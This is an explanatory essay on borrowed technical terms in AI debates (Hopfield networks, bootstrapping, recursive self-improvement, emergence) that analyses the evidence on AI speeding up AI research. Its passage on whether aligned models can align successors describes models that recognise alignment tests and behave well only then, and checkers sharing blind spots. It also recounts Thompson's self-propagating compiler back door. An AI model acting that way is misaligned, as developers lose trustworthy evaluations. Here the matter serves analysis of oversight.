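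The valleys of a spin glass lie at random, which makes it useless as a memory. Hopfield placed them where he wanted with a rule from neuroscience, Hebb's rule, under which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Hopfield's neurons had the values 0 and 1. In the version with +1 and −1, which is closer to the magnets, the weight wᵢⱼ of the connection between units i and j is the product of their values in a pattern, added up over all the patterns to be stored. The energy is

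E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i. The sum counts every pair twice, and the ½ corrects for that.

To update unit k, one computes hₖ = Σ wₖⱼ sⱼ, the weighted sum of the other units' states. The unit becomes +1 if hₖ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it keeps its state if hₖ is zero. Suppose that the weights are symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), that no unit has a connection to itself, and that units update one at a time. Then an update can never raise E:

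1. When unit k changes, only the terms of E that contain sₖ change. By symmetry they come in equal pairs, so together they are −sₖhₖ.
2. Since the unit has no connection to itself, hₖ does not contain sₖ and stays the same during the update.
3. A unit changes only if its state and hₖ have opposite signs. Before the change −sₖhₖ equals +|hₖ|, and afterwards it equals −|hₖ|, so E falls by 2|hₖ|. If the unit keeps its state, E stays the same.

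A network of N units has only 2ᴺ possible states. Every change of state lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a state it has left. As long as every unit keeps being updated, the network must eventually stop at a state that no single update would change.

A network of three units can show this. Hebb's rule stores the pattern (+1, −1, +1) by setting w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = +1 and w₂₃ = −1, which makes the energy s₁s₂ − s₁s₃ + s₂s₃. The stored pattern has energy −3. Damaging it by changing the second unit gives (+1, +1, +1), which has energy +1. The weighted sum for unit 1 is then −1 + 1 = 0, so that unit keeps its state. The sum for unit 2 is −1 − 1 = −2, so it changes to −1 and the energy drops by 4, to −3. The network is back at the stored pattern, and further updates change nothing. The mirror image (−1, +1, −1) also has energy −3, so storing a pattern in this network also stores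 its opposite.

The other two conditions matter as much as symmetry. If two units with a connection of +1 start at +1 and −1 and update at the same moment, each takes the other's state, and they keep swapping forever. A unit with a strong negative connection to itself would change state every time it updated.

### How many patterns a network can hold

In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, the network almost always recalled 5 stored patterns exactly. With 15 stored patterns, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different. He estimated the storage limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron.

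A calculation shows why there is a limit. When a network of N units stores m random patterns and is put in one of them, that pattern contributes about N to each unit's weighted sum, in the right direction. The other patterns contribute random noise that typically totals about √(mN). At m = 0.14N, the correct contribution is about 2.7 times the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, it outweighs the correct contribution in about 0.4 percent of units. This calculation alone doesn't determine the limit, because those wrong units add to the noise in all the others, and the errors may die out or spread.

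To follow the errors further, physicists used mathematics they had developed for spin glasses. In *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) found that the network works as a memory up to about 0.14 patterns per unit, but that the stored patterns are the deepest valleys only below 0.05. Between the two figures, the network can still recall a pattern if it starts close enough to it, even though other valleys are deeper.

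Their calculation used the replica method, in which one computes an average over several identical copies of the system and then lets the number of copies go to zero. This is not a rigorous proof. The simplest version assumes that all the copies are interchangeable. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, gives its result as 0.137906, and as 0.138186 without that assumption. Stojnic reached both values by a different method. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* reports that an early attempt at the correction incorrectly gave 0.144. The best rigorous lower bound Stojnic cites for this definition of the limit is 0.113, well below the calculated values, but the replica results, Stojnic's method and the simulations all agree on about 0.14.

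The limit of 0.138 patterns per unit applies to very large networks that use Hebb's rule, store random patterns and may make a few errors. For perfect recall, the limit for a network of N units is about N/(2 ln N), which gives 72 patterns instead of 138 for 1,000 units. Similar patterns cause errors sooner. When Hopfield stored two that differed in only 10 of 100 places, their energy valleys often merged. Other learning rules can store many more patterns, and one stores as many as there are units, according to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024). The 0.138 limit therefore doesn't apply to neural networks in general, and it can't be used to estimate how many facts a language model can hold, because developers don't train language models with Hebb's rule.

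### What asymmetric weights take away

Suppose unit 2 affects unit 1 with weight +1, while unit 1 affects unit 2 with weight −1. Unit 1 then copies unit 2, and unit 2 takes the opposite value of unit 1. Starting from (+1, +1) and updating in turn, the pair goes to (+1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, +1) and back to (+1, +1), and repeats this cycle forever. The two weights cancel in the formula for E, so the energy is zero in all four states and can no longer be used to predict where the network will go.

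A borrower whose network is not symmetric loses the guarantee that the energy never rises and the network settles. The calculation of the storage limit also no longer applies, because it starts from the same energy function. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) states that the energy landscape exists only for symmetric networks.

A network with asymmetric weights may still store memories. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 neurons with random asymmetric weights, and they usually settled into a stable state, though some cycled between two states or wandered within a small region. When he stored patterns and then kept only one direction of each connection, errors became more common but the stable states remained. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* reports that a network with the best choice of asymmetric weights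 can store up to two random patterns per unit. Showing that a network's weights are asymmetric therefore establishes that the proof that it settles doesn't apply, but not that the network fails to settle or can't store anything.

### Why models travel better than words

The Ising model of magnets has been applied in very different fields. A 2001 lecture by Sherrington was titled "On magnets, microchips, memories and markets". In *Magnetized Memories*, Knuuttila and Loettgers explain such transfers with the idea of a *model template*, a mathematical structure combined with a general concept that does not belong to any one subject. For the Ising model, the concept is cooperation, in which many simple parts interact to produce behaviour that no single part has. When Hopfield adapted the model to neurons, he kept the energy function and the concept of cooperation. He replaced the magnetic field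 with signals between neurons, chose the connections by Hebb's rule, and added a rule for how the system changes over time, which the magnetic models lacked.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that scientists who transfer a template can often do without analogy, because they can check directly whether its assumptions hold in the new system. Knuuttila and Loettgers doubt this. Nothing in the mathematics of magnets suggests that remembering a face is like settling into a state of lower energy, and they point out that "temperature" in the Hopfield model corresponds to nothing measurable in neural networks.

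They are right about how Hopfield got the idea, and about the brain. Hopfield acknowledged that real neurons need not connect in both directions, so his model was a hypothesis about the brain. But the author of a computer program chooses the weights and the order of updates, and can check that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ by reading through a table of numbers. If the conditions hold, the energy cannot rise, no matter how little the program resembles a magnet. The analogy would have failed Hesse's first condition, since magnets and memories have no obvious features in common. Norton's account fits the finished result better, because the proof depends only on facts about the program.

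Mathematical models transfer better than words because they come with stated conditions. A sceptic who doubts that the energy argument applies to some network can ask about symmetry, self-connections and the order of updates, and get a definite answer to each. The word *entropy*, used without its formula, has no comparable conditions to check. But an equation alone doesn't make a transfer sound. Liu wrote one for the growing disorder of AI agents without deriving it from anything, and the equation in the Reynolds analogy is false for liquids.

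Together, the four accounts and the Hopfield case suggest six questions to ask about an argument that borrows a technical term:

1. What exactly is the result in the source field, and which conditions does its proof or experiment depend on?
2. Which of those conditions hold in the AI system, which fail, and which has nobody checked?
3. Does the argument carry over the relations that produce the result, or only a feature that the two cases happen to share?
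4. What measured fact about the AI system supports the conclusion, and would it be enough without the borrowed term?
5. If a condition fails, which conclusions depended on it, and which have other evidence behind them?
6. Is the author proposing something to test, or asking readers to act as if it were already established?

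## Bootstrapping, from resampled data to self-improving AI

Pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps once meant doing the impossible. Several fields have since made *bootstrapping* a technical term. Statisticians use it for a way of estimating error, reinforcement-learning researchers for learning from one's own predictions, programmers for building a tool with an earlier version of itself, and philosophers for the fallacy of using a source of information to confirm its own reliability. People who write that AI will "bootstrap itself to superintelligence" rarely say which of these they mean, and what one should expect depends on the meaning.

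### Resampling a benchmark

Bradley Efron introduced the statistical bootstrap in 1979. A researcher with one sample wants to know how much the result would vary if someone collected another sample of the same size. Collecting many samples is expensive, so Efron let the existing one stand in for the population:

1. Draw n observations at random from the n in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
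2. Compute the quantity of interest, such as an average, on the new sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the spread of the results as an estimate of the error.

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 benchmark tasks. The resampled scores have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of 70%, from about 61% to 79%.

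This assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose instead that they form ten groups of ten, each about a different computer program, and that a model solves all ten tasks in a group if it understands the program and none if it doesn't. The researcher then has ten observations instead of 100, and has to resample whole groups. The standard deviation becomes √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14.5 points, and the interval runs from about 42 to 98 percent. Resampling single tasks would give an interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

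Bootstrapping also works badly for some quantities, including the largest value in a sample. About 63 percent of large resamples contain the original largest value, and none contains a larger one, though a new sample easily could. This matters for benchmarks that compare a model with the best human attempt.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the bootstrap to compute intervals for its *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within a family, then attempts at a task. The resulting intervals cover luck in the attempts and in which tasks of this kind ended up in the collection, but not the choice of this kind of task. If every task in the collection has a clear goal and automatic scoring, so does every task in a resample,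 and the interval would look the same even if models were hopeless at vaguer work.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled labour, while *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grow roughly tenfold a year. Once a model solves nearly everything in the collection, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the curve METR fits to the results, and resampling cannot test whether that curve is right for tasks longer than any in the collection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

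An experiment in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives an idea of how large the error from unrepresentative tasks can be. The benchmark measures how well models design machine-learning experiments, relative to human experts, who score 1. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function, which researchers usually don't have in practice. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, below the 95% interval of 0.64 to 1.85 that resampling had given for the ordinary version. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scoring function.

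### Learning from an estimate

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect in total from each situation, or state, s. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, the program moves from state s to state s′, receives a reward R, and updates its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

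The step size α is a small number such as 0.1, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If V(s) is 10, V(s′) is 12, the reward is 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 12 − 10) = 10.3. The program has learned something without waiting for the game to end. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the program corrects one estimate with another. (Neuroscientists later used the error in the brackets to explain signals from dopamine neurons.)

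Bootstrapping works in reinforcement learning because the program learns from real rewards as well as its own estimates, and because the value at the end of a game is known to be zero. Accurate estimates spread backwards from there. If the program stores a separate number for each state, keeps visiting every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the correct values.

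The estimates can diverge when the program bootstraps, its estimates for different states share parameters, and it updates states in proportions that differ from how often its own behaviour would visit them. Suppose two states have estimated values w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable number. The first state always leads to the second, which ends the game, and there are never any rewards, so the correct value of w is zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, an update of the first state changes w to w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w. A program that updates only this state makes w about 2,200 times larger in 100 updates. If the program also updates the second state each time it gets there, that update multiplies w by 0.6, so each pass through the game multiplies w by about 0.65 and the estimate shrinks towards zero.

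### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, which seems to require that the compiler already exist. They solve this by writing a small compiler in an older language and using it to translate the full one. The full compiler can then translate its own source code.

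Suppose the new compiler's output runs twice as fast as the old one's. The first working copy of the new compiler is slow, because the old compiler translated it. When that copy translates the compiler's source, it produces a second copy that runs twice as fast. The second copy then produces a third that is identical to it, because the same source and the same rules give the same output. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, build it three times and check that the last two copies match. Self-compilation therefore improves the compiler only once, and any further improvement requires someone to write a better compiler.

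Compilers can also pass faults to the compilers they translate. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the login program and copies the code that does this into any compiler it translates. The attacker can then delete that code from the source, and later compilers will still add the back door. David Wheeler later developed a way to detect this using a second compiler from an independent origin. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source, and the resulting compiler translates the same source again. If the final copy matches the suspect exactly, the suspect contains nothing that its source does not, unless both compilers contain the same hidden code.

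### A gauge that certifies itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. It reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right this time. After 100 such apparent successes, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen raised a similar problem in 2002 about someone who reasons that a table looks red, so it is red, so their colour vision is working.

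Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even when the believer has no evidence that the process is reliable. On that view, the driver seems to know everything she needs to conclude that the gauge works. Hardly anyone thinks she has learned this, but philosophers disagree about which step to reject. Some say she doesn't know the tank is full until she has a reason to trust the gauge, while others accept that she knows it but deny that she can use such knowledge to build up a track record for the gauge.

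This follows from probability theory, in which evidence should raise her confidence in the gauge only if it is more likely when the gauge works than when it doesn't. A gauge stuck at "full" would also have scored 100 out of 100 by its own readings, so the 100 successes are not evidence that the gauge works. Checking it against a dipstick can provide evidence. Suppose a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95 percent of the time and a stuck one 30 percent. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and ten independent agreements multiply them by about 100,000.

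### Will AI bootstrap itself to superintelligence?

People who predict this usually have in mind something like the compiler, a tool that builds its own successor. The compiler stops improving after one round, so the prediction needs premises that the analogy does not supply:

1. AI can do work that improves AI.
2. The improved AI does more of this work, or does it better.
3. Each round of improvement leads to another at least as large.
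4. This continues until AI is far more capable than people.

A simple series shows how much depends on premise 3. Let r be each round's gain divided by the previous round's gain, with all gains measured as percentages of the starting level. If the first gain is 10 percent and r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 percent. At r = 0.9 it approaches 100 percent. At r = 1 every round adds another 10 points, so the total grows without limit. At r = 1.1 the total passes 570 percent after 20 rounds and grows faster with each round.

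Whether r is above or below 1 matters less than it may seem. With a first gain of 100 percent, r = 0.9 gives a total gain of 1,000 percent, which might be enough for superintelligence, and people also keep adding computing power and their own ideas. An r that starts above 1 may fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. The series also doesn't show how long each round takes. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into twice the time of the first.

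The value of r, like the growth rate in Bostrom's equation, depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. The same three improvements might be gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points on one benchmark and 10, 12 and 15 points on another.

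### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Premises 1 and 2 have good support. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

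The main published measurement is of AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval does not cover. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

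Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

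*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. Since training compute is not growing any faster, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each, so improving methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so the best guess for today from Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, is about ten times.

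Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is striking but not strong evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

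A single doubling of the pace does not settle premise 3, because that premise compares successive rounds. If progress went from 10 points a year to 20 and then stayed at 20, r might well be below 1, with growing computing power making up the difference. A further rise to 40, with computing power growing no faster than before, would be much better evidence that r is at least 1. Cotra's subtitle explicitly includes the same assumption, presenting superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation *if* the acceleration compounds.

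In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts in favour of premise 3, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Sceptics still should not assume by default that feedback is weak. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and *METR Time Horizons* had expected a doubling around early 2028.

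### Estimating the feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn come closest to measuring something like r. In TasteVal, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

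Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and then the runs within each task, which gave a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mostly because there were only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. Resampling also cannot show what another expert would have achieved. Because the baseline is a best attempt, another expert could raise it but not lower it.

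The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn scored only the quality of the final result, ignoring how much computing it took, the doubling time was 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both figures come from the same runs, so this is a case of Lewis's problem. The compute multiplier seems the better measure when experiments limit research, and the quality of results matters more if the goal is something no one has done before.

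To see what the trend implies, Jaffe and Sherburn put it into a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress in AI methods sustains itself if each point on Epoch AI's index adds more than 0.154 to the logarithm of research effort, which means raising research effort by about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect at about 0.09. Dividing that estimate by the threshold gives about 0.58, which serves as r, so an initial gain of 10 percent would lead to a total gain of about 24 percent.

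Jaffe and Sherburn also account for better-designed experiments, which get more out of the same chips. The compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 index points, so each point adds (ln 2)/4.6, or about 0.151, to the logarithm of effective computing power. With this effect included, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to researcher quality. That result assumes that the laboratory is fully automated and that a trend from small, quickly scored tasks holds for research at the largest scale. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Depending on which reasonable assumptions are used, r can be above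 or below 1.

One reason r might be lower than the trend suggests is that TasteVal gives the models their problems instead of having them choose. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found none on one, in which models write code without tools and get five attempts. But that measure had only about a year of data on older models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration.

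TasteVal provides only limited evidence that AI models can't invent new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 official submissions from the models and found none with a structurally new component. But they found none among the human experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not require invention. Hall and Myers also note that AI is solving very hard open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a more specific weakness in judging results. It rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

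### Is recursive self-improvement incoherent?

*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) rejects the prediction without considering r. It starts from the claim that the term sounds technical but has no technical definition. That complaint is often fair, but the four premises and the series above give this term a testable definition.

The rest of the argument comes from a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the post reproduces. It holds that to improve itself, an AI would have to see itself from outside, as a programmer sees code, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out because no system can be both the object of an analysis and the framework for it. Gödel's first theorem applies to consistent formal systems that can express enough arithmetic and whose axioms a procedure can list. In any such system, some true statement cannot be proved. It does not follow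 that a program cannot examine or improve its own code. Compilers routinely translate their own code. An engineer who wants a faster program can measure its speed without proving every truth about it, and an AI can do the same.

The post also says, largely correctly, that nobody, including the network itself, can read a network's billions of weights as a programmer reads code. But developers improve models without reading the weights, by changing the training data and methods and testing the result. An AI can do this work on a successor that is a separate system. The post accepts that people already use AI to build better AI and that this process, which METR measured, is speeding up. Its objection applies only to a machine that improves itself through complete insight into itself, which the prediction does not require.

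Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relied entirely on proofs within one such system could not use them to certify that the system is consistent. A less formal version of this difficulty arises when models have to certify other models.

### Can each aligned model align the next?

A model is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Some people hope that if developers align one model, it can help align a more capable successor, which can help align the next, and so on. This reasoning has the form of a proof by induction, with a first case (some model is aligned) and a step (an aligned model produces another aligned model).

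The step doesn't follow from the meaning of *aligned*. An aligned model would try to find its successor's faults, but it may fail, especially if the successor is more capable. Small failure rates also compound. If each handover succeeds 95 percent of the time, ten in a row succeed about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, ten in a row succeed about 90 percent of the time. Shared blind spots are worse, because a fault that one model can't detect may pass through every generation, like Thompson's back door.

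If the only evidence that a model's judgement is sound comes from other models in the same line, the developers are in the position of Vogel's driver. In a small example from TasteVal, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating in every run, including Opus 5.5's own, and flagged none of that model's official submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed the auditor's flags by hand, which catches false accusations but not missed cheating. To estimate how much the auditor misses, someone would have to plant known violations or read a random sample of the runs it passed.

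The circle is easier to break when a model's work can be checked without trusting the model. A person can run a test case that exposes a bug, and a simple program can verify a formal proof. Much of alignment research is harder to check. Researchers at Anthropic give the example of detecting whether a model is deceptive, which depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to it. They also want to know whether models can judge research proposals well, since a poor choice of direction wastes a lot of time. For the tasks that are hardest to verify, they have to use human judgement as the standard.

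A model from another company can also serve as an outside check to the extent that its mistakes are independent, as with Wheeler's second compiler, but the mistakes of models trained on much the same text may not be. Outside evaluators can disagree with a developer, as when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But METR depended on Anthropic for access to the data.

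Planting faults lets a developer measure how often checkers detect them, but only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Recent models are also getting better at telling alignment tests from ability tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass. A developer who wants models to do the checking therefore has to test every generation of checkers on cases with known answers, and show that those cases resemble the faults that matter in use.

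## Emergence and the dispute over sudden abilities

Forecasters of self-improving AI usually draw a curve through past models and extend it. This works only if abilities grow fairly steadily, and some seem not to. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of three-digit addition. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. Many AI researchers call such abilities *emergent*. Physicists and philosophers had already used the word for decades, mostly for things that need not be sudden.

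### What people mean by emergence

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest of science. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns inside out about thirty billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the laws requires. A sugar molecule from a plant is much larger and stays left- or right-handed. Chemists who study sugars need the concept of handedness, which they would be unlikely to have come up with by studying the laws alone.

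Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. Mark Bedau calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts but one can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. David Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if one could not deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. Chalmers thought consciousness was the only clear case. Anyone with a language model's weights and enough time can calculate every output, so the model's abilities are at most weakly emergent.

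The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities are genuinely emergent, as in other complex natural systems, and that disputes over metrics miss the point. One reason is that changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can affect the trained network as much as choosing all the weights afresh. But Havlík also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so it is unpredictable in the way weather is, which is weak emergence. Havlík's other reason is that an ability such as recognizing cats belongs to the network as a whole and not to any one neuron. But nobody calls the weight of a heap of sand emergent, even though it doesn't belong to any one grain either.

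Scientists who study complex systems often use "emergence" more specifically, to mean that a system has an *effective theory*. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but an engineer can predict how it flows through a pipe from its density, viscosity, pressure and speed. These variables "screen off" the molecules, meaning that someone who knows the variables gains nothing useful by also knowing where each molecule is. Krakauer and colleagues take this to be the real point of Anderson's essay. They treat a compressed description that still predicts the system as the minimum for any claim of emergence, a standard that doesn't require abrupt change.

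AI researchers mostly use the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper also calls this change a phase transition, a term with much stricter conditions in physics. It also cites Anderson, but for the idea that changes in quantity can lead to changes in quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches this definition, alongside the main criticism of it. Other researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it, or because it surprised them.

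These meanings are easy to mix up in an argument. Someone might say that abilities emerge as models grow, that emergent properties cannot be predicted even in principle, and that nobody can therefore know what the next model will do. The first premise is true in Wei and colleagues' sense of "emergent", but the second is true only in Chalmers's. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", the paper by Wei and colleagues, makes a milder version of the same inference when it states that emergent abilities are absent in smaller models and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolating those models' performance. Scores that are all zero cannot be extrapolated, but some other measurement of the same small models might still predict the ability.

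### What the stricter sense requires

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and apply the word when at least some of them hold:

1. *Scaling.* Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
2. *Criticality.* The system changes rapidly as some quantity varies, and here too the new organization has a new description.
3. *Compression.* The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
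4. *Novel bases.* The system finds a new internal "alphabet" from which it can build up many different cases.
5. *Generalization.* What the system gained on one task also works on different ones.

A jump from 8 to 80 percent on an addition test does not by itself meet any of these. The first four concern the inside of the network, which a score doesn't reveal, and the fifth concerns other tasks. Krakauer and colleagues compare the jump to a computer program that does nothing useful until the programmer adds the last control loop. The program's performance then improves abruptly, but nobody would call that emergence.

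They are especially demanding about language models because of where a model's structure comes from. In what they call *knowledge-out* emergence, many simple parts produce a complicated structure, as when silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, which generates a voltage under pressure. In *knowledge-in* emergence, a system draws its structure from a complicated environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts every parameter of a model to fit an enormous amount of text, so an impressive behaviour may just reproduce structure already in the text. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, and the examples they give include flocks of birds and error-correcting memories like Hopfield's, but one has to look inside the network to tell whether a language model does.

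Researchers have traced sudden jumps in a few simple skills to a reorganization inside the model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, in ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability a model gave to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. Over the same interval, some of its attention heads (the units that decide how much weight each earlier token gets) changed from spreading their weight almost evenly to picking out the previous token or the token to copy. When the researchers imposed the new attention patterns on the older copy, it recovered most of the difference in performance. The reorganization behind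 this jump has a short description: find where the current token appeared before, and copy what came next.

Evidence of emergence can also appear without any jump. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. They call this only a possible case of compression, because another study found something closer to a large "bag of heuristics".

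### Intelligence and the mathematics of 2026

Krakauer and colleagues also ask whether language models have *emergent intelligence*, meaning the ability to solve a wide range of problems with a few compact ideas and little effort. They see little reason to expect it. They think language models might surpass people at many tasks, but in the way calculators do at arithmetic, whereas a gifted mathematician works mainly by analogy.

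The comparison with calculators soon failed as a guide to what models would do in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" reported (Understanding AI, November 2026). In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, according to "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). A calculator carries out procedures that its designers built in, but nobody had a procedure for either problem, and a model cannot have memorized a proof that did not exist.

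These results do not refute all of the original claim, because Krakauer and colleagues count economy as part of intelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which is not compact, but the five-page version is. Neither length shows how much computation the search took. If the definition of intelligence includes energy use, a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still not qualify. Defining the word this way is legitimate, but then "language models are not intelligent" implies nothing about what they can do.

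### Does the jump come from the metric?

Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. In another task, Word in Context, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that a different design might fix this. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

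"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" stresses that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 tasks, PaLM (62 billion parameters) did better than chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. PaLM may have had better training data. A sentence such as "arithmetic emerges at 13 billion parameters" therefore describes one family of models trained in one way.

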